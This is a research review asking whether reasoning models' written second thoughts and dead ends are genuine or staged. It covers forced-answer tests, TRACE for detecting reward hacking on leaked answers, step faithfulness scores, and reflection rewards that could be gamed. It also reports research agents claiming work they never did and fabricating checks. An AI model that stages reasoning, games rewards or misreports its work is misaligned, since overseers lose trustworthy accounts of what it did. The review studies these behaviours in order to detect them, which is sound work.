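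The experiment doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the decision, though. The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote, so the steering could have changed the decision through the reasoning as well as before it. Qwen's results suggest that it may have. At the strongest setting, steering towards a tool call in the same test set reversed 62% of decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off. That difference would be hard to explain if the written reasoning played no part.

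### A leaked answer behind a long trace

A suspiciously early answer can also reveal cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a test called TRACE, based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. They cut a reasoning trace at several points, force the model to answer at each, and plot the average reward against the share of the trace used. The score is the area under that curve.

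For example, suppose that forced answers at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a trace earn average rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1. The area under this curve is 0.95. A model that needs its reasoning might earn 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, for an area of about 0.33. TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the average for the same model before training.

The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt included the correct answer to a math problem, disguised as the problem's number. In another, the scoring program accepted any negative answer. To test whether a model was cheating by using the leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

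With the leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0. F1 combines the share of cheating responses caught with the share of flagged responses that were actually cheating. A 72-billion-parameter language model that judged only the text levelled off at about 0.7. In a programming version, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the text monitor scored less than 0.1.

In one trace, the model had to count certain triangles formed by the corners of a cube, and the problem's number revealed the answer, 24. Forced answering showed that the model could give 24 early, yet it wrote a wrong intermediate result and then appeared to correct itself. This looks very much like a staged error that came out of reinforcement learning, although the training rewarded only the final answer, so the model earned no reward for the correction itself.

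TRACE doesn't show why an answer came early. The researchers acknowledge that a model which overthinks easy questions will score high without cheating, and that multiple-choice questions encourage guessing from the options. They suggest measuring how much overthinking raises the score by comparing the model before and after training on questions with no loophole. They also expect penalizing high scores during training would teach a model to hide the shortcut until the end of the trace.

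### A readable answer is not yet a decision

The main objection to all this work is that a model can contain information it has not acted on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) explicitly raises this objection against the Boppana paper. In its experiments on calculations with carries, probes could read the carries more accurately at the prompt than during the trace. Yet the model's answer when asked directly changed a good deal during the trace, and usually became stably correct only near the end. One explanation the paper offers is that reasoning temporarily favours other partial results until recalculation or checking restores the right one.

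This is a strong objection to using a probe alone. It has less force against forced answering, which shows what the model would say, and less still against results like those of Scalena and colleagues, where the answer also doesn't change. Steering experiments weaken the objection too, because they show that the directions found by probes can influence the outcome. Li and colleagues removed the answer's direction from the activations, which changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases. But that maximum comes from only 20 cases, and some of the altered models just repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect came from garbled output.

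A second objection is that the model may keep checking to guard against mistakes, even if it already has a preferred answer. In one of R1's traces in the Boppana paper, the question was about the output of a line of Python 3. R1 leaned towards the choice that would be right in Python 2, and after it had considered every option, the probe predicted that answer with 90% confidence. At step 38, R1 noticed the difference between the versions and changed its answer. Anyone who had stopped at 90% would have called the rest of the trace performative and been left with the wrong answer.

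Boppana and colleagues found that their R1 probes were well calibrated, so a prediction made with 90% confidence should be wrong about one time in ten. Esakkiraja and colleagues could read a decision before the trace began, but in up to a fifth of cases it didn't match the final one, so there too the model may sometimes have changed its decision during the trace.

Extra checking doesn't always help. Li and colleagues had models verify their finished reasoning, using 40 questions per benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0% to 40% on GPQA-Diamond and fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on PrOntoQA. (A score of 0% on four-option questions is worse than guessing, so part of the gain may come from giving a readable answer.) The researchers report that checking helped where the model was weakly committed and could do harm where it was strongly committed. If that holds up, extra checking is most useful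 when a probe's confidence is moderate.

These readings are better for comparing models than for judging a single passage. If a developer adds a bonus for reconsidering, and most of the new second thoughts appear in traces where confidence was already above 90% and never changed, staging would be the most likely explanation. Some of those passages could still be checks that would have changed the answer if they had failed. Researchers can only find out by altering what the model has written. None of these studies trained a model with such a bonus.

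## Does the answer depend on the steps written before it?

The answer usually depends on a few of the steps. When researchers alter a single step in a reasoning trace, the model mostly gives the same answer, and a small share of steps accounts for most of the changes in the answer. But some steps matter in ways that altering them doesn't reveal, and text can help a model even when its content is irrelevant.

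Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut traces short, inserted mistakes, reworded the traces or replaced them with dots, then checked whether the answer changed. In the tests that cut traces short, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

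### Necessity and sufficiency

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed a version that scores every step, called the True-Thinking Score. They treat each sentence as a step. To score a step s, they force the model to answer right after it and record the probability of y*, the answer the model gives after its full trace. They then replace s with an altered step s′ and record the probability again. Finally, they alter the earlier steps, changing the context C to C′, and repeat both measurements.

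necessity = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The method alters a step by shifting its numbers up or down by 1, 2 or 3, or by deleting the step if it has no numbers. In the context, it changes only the numbers. It uses absolute values because a step that leads the model away from y* still influences the model.

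Suppose that, with the original context, the probability of y* is 0.98 when the step is intact and 0.97 when it is altered. With the altered context, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10. Necessity is then 0.01, sufficiency is 0.30, and the score, their average, is 0.155. Judged by necessity alone, the step would have looked decorative, meaning that altering it barely changes the model's answer.

### Would the check rescue a wrong answer?

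Sufficiency matters most for checks. In the honest fence trace, the model has already reached 13 when it writes "13 posts leave 12 gaps, and 12 × 5 = 60." Changing that line will hardly affect the answer, because the earlier working still supports 13. So nearly any check that passes will have low necessity, even if it is useful.

Now suppose the researchers change the earlier working so that it leads to 15 posts, but leave the check as it was. If the model still answers 13, it is using the check. If it answers 15, it has ignored the check, which contradicts the working. This comes close to testing whether the check would catch an error.

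This isn't quite the same test, though, because the check comes from a trace with no mistakes and so starts from 13 posts. A model that had really reached 15 would write its own check, and the score doesn't show whether that check would find the mistake. A check might also score well just by repeating the answer, so the unneeded check in the staged trace, "12 + 1 = 13", could change the model's answer from 15 back to 13 just as effectively.

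A low score can also mean two things. Sufficiency is zero if the probability of y* is 0.97 with or without the intact check, because the model can work out the answer from the question and doesn't need the check. It is also zero if the probability is 0.02 both times, because the model follows the faulty working and fails to use a check it needed.

### How much of a trace is decorative?

On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those written by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters. Larger models generally had fewer such steps, but the best performer, Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B, still had nearly 30%. Influence was concentrated in a few steps. When Zhao and colleagues scored a 7-billion-parameter model's steps on AIME problems, the average was about 0.03, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7.

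Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, a model calculates the side of an octagon and rounds it to 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait", recalculates with more decimal places, gets 4.1421356, and rounds that to 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

If low-scoring steps do little, removing them should have little effect on a model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from what remained. It kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly made it worse. This is good evidence that the ranking is useful, but weaker evidence that the model could have reached the answer without ever writing the removed steps, since the remaining steps may include results that the removed ones helped produce.

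The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces pruned in this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average output fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but its own table shows a 33% reduction, so 66% is probably the share of tokens that remained. On GSM8K, output fell by 20%.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could use a check it had ignored. They chose cases where the earlier steps contained errors, a later check was correct, and the model still gave the wrong answer. On the tokens of the check, they steered the model along the average difference in activations between steps that scored at least 0.9 and steps that scored 0. At the most effective layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases.

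The check therefore contained usable information that the model didn't use. This is stronger evidence for decorative checks than the low scores are, because these models had not worked out the answer some other way. However, the researchers introduced the errors, and a model may treat its own mistakes differently.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that their score could serve as a training reward, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) develops a related causal measure for that purpose.

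### Theatre or redundancy?

The researchers' random edits can make a useful step look decorative. In one of the paper's examples, a model checks a trigonometric identity. The edits turn a 1 into a 4 and the square of a sine into a fifth power, and the model's confidence barely changes. The model may have ignored the check, or it may have disregarded the altered line because it no longer made sense, as a careful human reader would.

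Stopping right after the step can also give a low score to a check that takes several sentences, because the check may not catch an error until its last line. In another trace, a model works out that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8 and decides to verify it by multiplying the percentages first. The low-scoring passage ends at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which wouldn't contradict the earlier answer even if the model had got 10 instead of 8. The contradiction would come in the next step, when the model multiplies 0.1 by 80.

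Redundancy may be the most serious problem. If a trace contains the same information in several places, altering one copy may not change the answer, even though the model needs at least one. The True-Thinking Score partly accounts for this. If a model derives a result twice, the first derivation can score on necessity because the second hasn't been written yet, and the second can score on sufficiency because the researchers have altered the first. But they alter only numbers in the context, so an idea repeated in words can remain.

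Other work suggests that steps are often redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes four ways of intervening on a single step, including deleting or paraphrasing it. All four had similar effects, which the paper attributes to models recovering the answer from other steps.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from models' written reasoning and compared the effect with the benefit of the reasoning as a whole. On GSM8K, written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 percentage points, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. They call this "scaffolding", meaning that the trace as a whole helps but no particular step is essential. The 3.6% figure therefore does not show that the model's reasoning was performative.

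Their more dramatic results need caution. They report that Kimi-K2.5 answers 2% of GSM8K questions correctly without reasoning and 96% with it. But they also report 3% accuracy without reasoning on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would score about 50%. They tried three prompt formats and rejected formatting as the cause, but a lack of reasoning does not easily explain a score so far below chance.

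Estimates also differ greatly between models and methods. In the same GSM8K test, deleting a sentence changed the answer 1.4% of the time for Kimi-K2.5 and 92.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter model with the low AIME scores is also distilled from R1, so the choice of test and questions may matter as much as the model family.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures redundancy by cutting steps from the end of correct traces. For four reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, over 60% of the steps could be removed without losing the right answer. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the figure was between 46% and 85%. These figures are probably too high, because the paper uses the largest cut that still gives a right answer, so a lucky early guess makes every later step count as redundant.

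### Continuing from a different sentence

Instead of editing a sentence and demanding an answer, researchers can let the model write a different one and carry on. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each sentence in a trace, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. A sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

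importance = Σ p′(a) × ln[p′(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a with the sentence, and p′(a) is the share without it. Suppose 80% of continuations reach 19 and 20% reach 20 when the sentence is included, but 30% reach 19 and 70% reach 20 when it is left out. The importance is then about 0.58, and it would be zero if the shares were the same in both cases.

By this measure, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. Forced answering gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable. The forced answer changes only when the calculation appears, so the calculation ranks above the plan.

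One trace shows the difference. Asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, the model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. At sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, which eventually gives 419,430 and the correct answer, 19. The chance of finishing with the right answer rises sharply at that sentence, but forced answering doesn't detect the change because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

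Here the first idea was a real dead end, and abandoning it changed the result. Later in the trace, the model notices that 19 conflicts with its earlier answer of 20 bits, rechecks the arithmetic, and works out why 20 was wrong. The researchers blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The decision to recheck the 20-bit answer strongly affected the sentence where the model noticed the conflict.

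*Thought Anchors* gives the best evidence here that written exploration can steer a model, but it contradicts the findings on decorative steps less than it first appears to. It covers just 20 traces, from 10 problems chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time, and alternatives are most likely to matter on such problems. The analysis also leaves out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, which is where late rechecks that change nothing would mostly fall.

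Resampling also has a redundancy problem, because a model may repeat a removed idea a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al., 2025) measures how many times a sentence must be resampled to keep its content out of the trace, and calls this the sentence's resilience. It then measures the sentence's effect with that content fully absent. In decision-making tasks, it found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. This is another reason to treat a low score from edited text as grounds for further testing rather than proof of staging.

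*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal features that are active both when a model predicts its answer and when it reasons in writing. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer, and keeping only them largely restored it. So the written reasoning and the answer can rely on the same concepts. But this doesn't show that the answer came from the written reasoning, because the concepts in both may have come from the question.

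### A search through the wrong maze

All these tests assume that if a step matters, it matters because of its content. Experiments with mazes challenge this assumption. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included logs from A*, a standard search algorithm. These logs list every cell the algorithm considers, including real dead ends.

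They then trained other models on the same mazes and correct routes, but shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze. On new mazes from the same generator, a model trained only on routes solved 10.0%, the model with correct logs solved 79.9%, and the one with shuffled logs solved 83.3%. With a second maze generator, the model with correct logs solved 56.2% and the one with shuffled logs solved 89.1%.

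None of the shuffled models' logs was a valid search of the given maze. Further training with GRPO raised the first shuffled model's score to 99.5%, but it still produced no valid logs. GRPO also raised the score of the second generator's correctly trained model from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Models that wrote logs of this kind did far better than the one that wrote none, even though the logs' content is entirely performative, describing dead ends in a maze the model isn't solving. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness in the logs, because they found that shuffling a small share of the training logs lowered accuracy, while shuffling most of them brought it back up. This may be because a model trained on correct logs learns to rely on its search and does worse when the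 search goes wrong, whereas a model trained on mostly shuffled logs learns to find the route without it.

This shows that models don't always need meaningful steps, but not that they ignore meaningful steps when they are there. On mazes from the first generator, 97.7% of the correctly trained model's right answers came with a valid log. The models were also tiny and wrote formal logs, although the researchers report broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. *Position* (2025), an essay against treating such text as a model's thoughts, argues more generally that a readable trace need not be causally connected to the answer.

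Trace length is no better a sign of effort. Palod and colleagues gave a model trained on correct logs 100 grids without any walls, where finding a route is trivial. It solved only 5, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Trace length matched how much searching A* needed, but only on mazes similar to the training ones. Large reasoning models may be better at matching length to difficulty, since those tested by Kang and colleagues wrote more reflection on harder problems, but a long trace alone still isn't evidence that the model explored.

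### Computing behind a row of dots

Meaningless text could help a model by giving it more room to compute. Each token adds a position at which the model can process the question again, whatever the token says. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) demonstrated this with a model of just 34 million parameters. The model had to decide whether any three numbers in a list added up to zero in each digit column, ignoring tens. For example, 15, 22 and 73 qualify, because 1 + 2 + 7 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

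The model learned to solve the task perfectly when a row of dots separated the list from the answer, but it failed without the dots, even after five times as much training. The dots let the model add many pairs of numbers in parallel, one pair at each position, and then look for a third number that completes the sum.

Dots can't replace a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the written result of the last. To learn to use the dots, the model had to see training examples that spelled out the sums in a form it could compute in parallel. Ordinary worked examples, where later steps depended on earlier ones, did not teach it this.

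In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from replacing a large model's reasoning with dots, but some newer models do benefit from such filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%, with no special training. Gains on other tasks were smaller. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Qwen3 480B gained nothing on addition.

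Brauer and colleagues tested whether the models were computing at the dots by copying the internal values stored there from one system of equations to another with a different intermediate result. This changed the answer in 34.7% of cases. In 6.4%, the model gave the first system's answer. Their decoding method also recovered the intermediate values from the activations in 82% to 94% of cases, although the text was only filler.

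A model can also produce useful filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, solved 28.7% of the equations when it had to answer directly and 45.8% when it first counted to 25. Counting has nothing to do with the equations, but it could give the model time to compute something it doesn't write down. Ritual reconsiderations, which may be just as irrelevant to the problem, could do the same. Nobody has shown that they do, and blocking words like "wait" in large models hurts performance only slightly, which suggests that any such benefit is often modest.

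This possibility complicates the definition of performative exploration, because a passage might help produce the answer even though the exploration it describes never happened. If the passage helps only by giving the model more room to compute, changing its numbers would have no effect, and replacing it with unrelated text of the same length, as Li and colleagues did, would preserve that room. Researchers could test for this by comparing accuracy after deleting a passage with accuracy after replacing it with an equal amount of filler. If accuracy falls only after deletion, the model needed the extra room but not the passage's content.

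## What does staged exploration look like in open-ended research?

In open-ended research, staged exploration looks like an ordinary record of failed attempts. An agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) reports that it tried an idea, found it wrong and moved on. On a mathematics question, researchers can alter such a passage and see whether the answer changes. This test is harder to apply to a research project, which may have no single answer and whose main result may be a dead end. A judge often has only a record such as the agent's notes, logs and paper, which may describe experiments the agent never ran, or real experiments that did not affect what it did next.

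### Paid to admit a dead end

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MetaResearcher*, propose a training scheme for agents that answer questions by searching a large store of web pages. One of its rewards is exploration credit in a very direct form:

R_reflection = β₁ × B + β₂ × S + β₃ × D/V

B is 1 if the reasoning trace explicitly acknowledges that an earlier search direction was unproductive. S is 1 if the agent changes its search strategy, for example from keywords to authors' names. D is the number of distinct sources the agent visited, V is its total number of page visits, and the βs are weights. This score then enters a larger sum:

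R = w_c × R_correctness + w_e × R_efficiency + w_r × R_reflection + w_d × R_diversity

The other terms reward a right answer, a small number of tool calls, and variety in queries and websites.

B depends only on whether the model says a search failed, not on whether it did, although the stated aim is genuine self-correction. Suppose w_r is 0.1 and β₁ and β₂ are both 0.4. On an easy question, eight attempts run the same searches and reach the right answer, but one adds a sentence calling an earlier direction unproductive. That sentence earns 0.04. Because the scheme trains with GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38, however small the weight is.

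Staging a change of strategy takes slightly more work. The agent can run a throwaway keyword search before the author search it already planned to run. Extra calls carry no penalty up to the number the designer expects the task to need. Beyond that, if the efficiency weight w_e is 0.1 and the efficiency score falls by 0.05 per call, the throwaway search lowers the reward by 0.005, while the change of strategy and the admission together add 0.08.

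B and S each count only once, so an agent can't keep raising its score by adding more dead ends. But an agent that finds the right page on its first attempt has no failure to admit, so it scores lower than one that invents a failure.

Yu and colleagues did not test for this. *MetaResearcher* is a design paper with planned experiments and projected training curves. One planned comparison adds the reflection reward to an outcome reward, which could show whether accuracy suffers. None of the planned measures counts how often the model admits failure when no search has failed, and the paper's discussion of limitations doesn't mention staged reflection.

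### Reflecting, then making the same mistake

A sincere-sounding admission may also have little effect on the next attempt. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published test question.

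Three language models graded the results. When a question failed, the model that had written it explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. In a comparison condition, the model retried without the explanation or advice.

The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, which sounds like successful reflection. But every failed question got a second chance, and these figures imply that only about 27% of second attempts succeeded, compared with 23% of first attempts. The result also depended on the task. When models had to invent questions, about 13% of second attempts succeeded, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they could look for existing trick questions outside the published tests, the figures were 44% and 29%. (Second attempts covered only the cases where a model had already failed, which may have been harder.)

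When second attempts failed, they had the same type of fault as the first in 85% of cases. A few faults were so common that chance alone would have produced about 75%, so the excess is real but modest. Plain retrying worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, which explained the failure, worked somewhat better overall, though not reliably for most individual models.

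In one trace, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It wrongly reasoned that the riddle was widely shared but did not belong to the test, and submitted it. On the second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again. Both times, the model mentioned the rule but did not properly check the riddle against it.

These models earned no reward for reflecting, so this isn't gaming. But it does show that an agent's admission of failure can be a poor guide to what it will do next. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may repair their mistakes more often.

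### Evidence that goes unused

Research agents can also run a real test and then ignore the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation and the identification of unknown chemicals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the agents' traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, then marked which steps depended on which.

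In 68% of traces, an agent gathered a result and never used it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis but never designed a test for it. Agents changed a belief because evidence refuted it in only 26% of traces, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%. They ignored evidence less often in tasks built around competing hypotheses, but still did so in 60% of those traces.

The tests covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, so the rates may not hold for current agents. One of these models also did the labelling. The labels depend on what agents wrote, so an agent that took account of a result without mentioning it could be labelled as ignoring it, and one that wrote "this changes my view" but carried on as before could be credited with an update.

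That second possibility matters because Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself must become a training target. If developers rewarded traces for containing updates, the 26% figure could rise quickly without agents becoming more responsive to evidence.

### Work that nobody did

Sometimes a model records a test it never ran. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these projects and submitted a paper, code and logs for each one. About half the projects were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails.

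None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The most common reasons for failing were claims of work the agents never did, mismatches between the paper and its code or protocol, and numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The instructions required every number in the paper to trace to a log. Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work leniently and backtracked too little.

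A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 papers that failed did not necessarily all contain invented results. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and was also the agent that passed most often, on 11 of its 15 papers. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a research paper written by an agent isn't proof that the agent did the work. The result doesn't show that training rewarded these claims.

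Judges have a harder task when they have no logs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for answers to science and mathematics questions that models had reached by guessing, searching or recall when the question called for a derivation. Their automatic judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Depending on the model, it flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of the right answers. In a sample that experts had labelled, the judge missed 39% of the shortcuts they found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions.

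Some models disclosed the guess, and others presented it as more certain than it was. One model, asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, got stuck on the analysis, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. Another had to find the longest tour of 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as "known", checked it on 4, 6 and 8 points, and gave no argument that it held in general.

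This is almost the reverse of performative exploration. The researcher finds a result by guessing or searching, then writes it up as something closer to a derivation. A researcher may reasonably guess a formula from three cases, but readers need to know that it was a guess and which other formulas the researcher tried.

In the clearest false check, a model claimed to have verified exhaustively that a number was prime, although it equals 23² × 1,867. Dividing by the primes in order would reveal the factor 23 on the ninth division. The automatic judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found the error. Ren and colleagues call the check fabricated, though the model could conceivably have made a mistake when dividing by 23. Either way, the model's report of the check provided no evidence that the number was prime.

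Models invented less when they were allowed to decline. Under the strictest of four prompts, which also banned shortcuts, flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and models declined 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

### What a blinded judge could see

A fuller record gives a judge more evidence. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent called MIRA. A planning model reads the record so far and writes a work order with an objective, an approach and success criteria. A second model carries out the order and reports back. The researchers trained only the planner. Its reward was the improvement in the best score so far on a provisional evaluation, so statements about dead ends earned no reward.

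They then compared the trained planner with the untrained one on 400 matched pairs of runs. The tasks were finding equations, discovering physical laws, improving neural networks and working out causal graphs. GPT-5.5 judged each pair without knowing which planner was which. It first assessed the research process from the work orders, reports and provisional scores. After that assessment was fixed, it saw the final results and decided which run's planning had contributed more to that run's result.

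| Behaviour | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|
| Revised its explanation or the form of its solution | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| Ran a test that separated competing ideas | 16.8% | 28.0% |
| Checked whether a gain held in other conditions | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Kept trying minor variants of an unproductive idea | 33.5% | 18.8% |

The judge credited the trained planner in 203 pairs and the untrained one in 131, with 66 ties or unclear cases. The final scores probably influenced the judge heavily. If we exclude the causal graphs, where many scores tied, the trained planner had the better final score in 178 pairs, and the judge credited it in 178. The totals don't prove that these were the same pairs, but the match is suspicious. On the neural-network tasks, the judge slightly preferred the untrained planner's process before it saw the results, by 53 pairs to 45, although the trained planner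 went on to win 55 of the 100.

Unlike someone reading only a reasoning trace, the judge could check whether a work order called for a test that would distinguish between two ideas, whether the next order responded to the report, and whether an agent was still adjusting a method that had stopped improving. It could also compare a claimed improvement with the evaluator's score.

The judge had no access to the planner's activations, so it couldn't determine whether the planner had already rejected an idea before ordering a test of it. Its evidence about each experiment came mainly from the executor's report. If an executor had invented a correlation that never affected a score, the judge would have been unlikely to detect it. Samanta and colleagues call the analysis descriptive and say that it doesn't establish which behaviours caused better results. The planner had no incentive to stage dead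 ends, so the study also doesn't show how reliable such a judge would be with a planner that had one.

### A real run that could not have mattered

Complete logs can expose a fabricated run, but they help less with a real run that was pointless from the start, because the code exists, the numbers match and every statement about the run is true. The repeated test commands that *Lean4AgenticRL* anticipates would be an example.

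One of MIRA's physics runs comes close to staged exploration. The agent found that a force followed an inverse-square law, and the trained planner then used the remaining experiments to gather more varied trajectories. Six rounds improved a provisional quality score by 0.006. Samanta and colleagues write that the new data no longer distinguished between competing laws, although collecting it could reasonably have exposed a hidden failure. The run's final score was 0.00085. The untrained planner, which ordered tests of how the force changed with distance, sign and magnitude, scored 1.000.

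A run can change an agent's beliefs only if its hypotheses make different predictions about the result. Suppose an agent is studying a weather model that makes large errors in winter, and the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the thermometer at Station 7 is faulty. It refits the model without that station's data, and the error stays the same. If that result had a 5% chance with a faulty thermometer and a 90% chance with a working one, the agent should lower its estimate of a fault from 40% to about 4%.

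Now suppose the agent refits the model with Station 7 still included. The error will stay about the same whether or not the thermometer is faulty, so the belief should remain at 40%. The agent has done just as much computing and can truthfully report that it "tested the Station 7 hypothesis and saw no improvement".

### One abandoned hypothesis, written down

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which agents log each hypothesis with its tests, the evidence, and their belief before and after. An invented record of the thermometer case, with a prediction and a changed plan added, might read:

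> I think there is a 40% chance that a faulty thermometer at Station 7 causes the large winter errors. Before testing this, I saved a prediction that removing the station would lower the average winter error from 3.0°C to below 2.2°C if the thermometer is faulty, but leave it between 2.8°C and 3.2°C if the thermometer is sound. I then refit the model three times without Station 7, from different random starting points, and got average errors of 2.9°C, 3.0°C and 3.1°C. I now put the chance at 4%, so I am cancelling the two-day correction of the station's past readings and will test whether missing snow data explains the errors.

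An agent could write all of this in seconds without running anything. How much harder staging becomes depends on what someone else can check.

| Part of the record | Cheap to fake | Costly to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis and belief | Naming an idea the agent has already rejected and calling it 40% likely | Making the idea fit everything the agent had already logged |
| Prediction | Writing it after seeing the result | Committing to it in a store the agent can't edit, before any run |
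| Test | Describing a refit that never happened | Producing code and logs that work when someone reruns them |
| Result | Typing three plausible numbers | Matching the numbers from an independent rerun |
| Changed plan | Cancelling work that the agent never intended to do | Dropping work from a plan saved earlier, then really doing something else |

The prediction is useful because it keeps the agent from reinterpreting the result afterward. If the error had fallen to 2.6°C, both forecasts would have been wrong, and the agent could not have claimed that it expected this. But an early timestamp proves little if the agent had already run the test privately.

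The belief is the hardest entry to check. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* reports that hypotheses later supported, refuted or left dormant started with largely overlapping beliefs, and only the final beliefs separated them. We would expect this pattern from an agent that didn't know the outcomes in advance. But the agent assigned its own starting beliefs, so an agent staging its dead ends could produce the same pattern by assigning reasonably high starting beliefs to hypotheses it knew would fail.

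So an agent that already knew the thermometer was sound could save the prediction, run all three refits and report them accurately, and only the 40% would be false. Staging the dead end would take three refits instead of a few sentences. The best evidence of the staging might be an earlier line in the log, where the agent had compared Station 7 with its neighbours and found no difference.

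## How can real exploration be credited without paying for the staged kind?

One way to test a reward for exploration before training with it is to calculate how much reward a fully staged trace would get. The safest designs give no reward for the writing itself and reward exploration only when it leads to a later success or a better action. But those designs need an answer key, a success signal or a simulator, which open-ended research often lacks.

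### A floor under second thoughts

Rewards for short answers can make a model stop reconsidering altogether. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, wanted shorter traces from a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 without losing that habit, so they added a penalty:

R = min(0, D/D₀.₂ − 1)

D is the number of reflection words ("wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but") in a response, divided by the response's length in tokens. Reflection words that come close together count once. D₀.₂ is the 20th percentile of D in the training data. A response with a density at or above D₀.₂ scores 0, however many reflection words it contains.

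Suppose the threshold is one reflection word per 200 tokens. A 1,000-token response with two such words has a density of 0.002 against a threshold of 0.005, so it loses 0.6. Three more uses of "wait", spaced apart and followed by nothing useful, would recover nearly all of that, and a fourth would add almost nothing. Staging therefore reduces the penalty, but only up to the threshold. The formula can also penalise a real dead end if the model writes "that fails, so try the other case" and uses none of the listed words.

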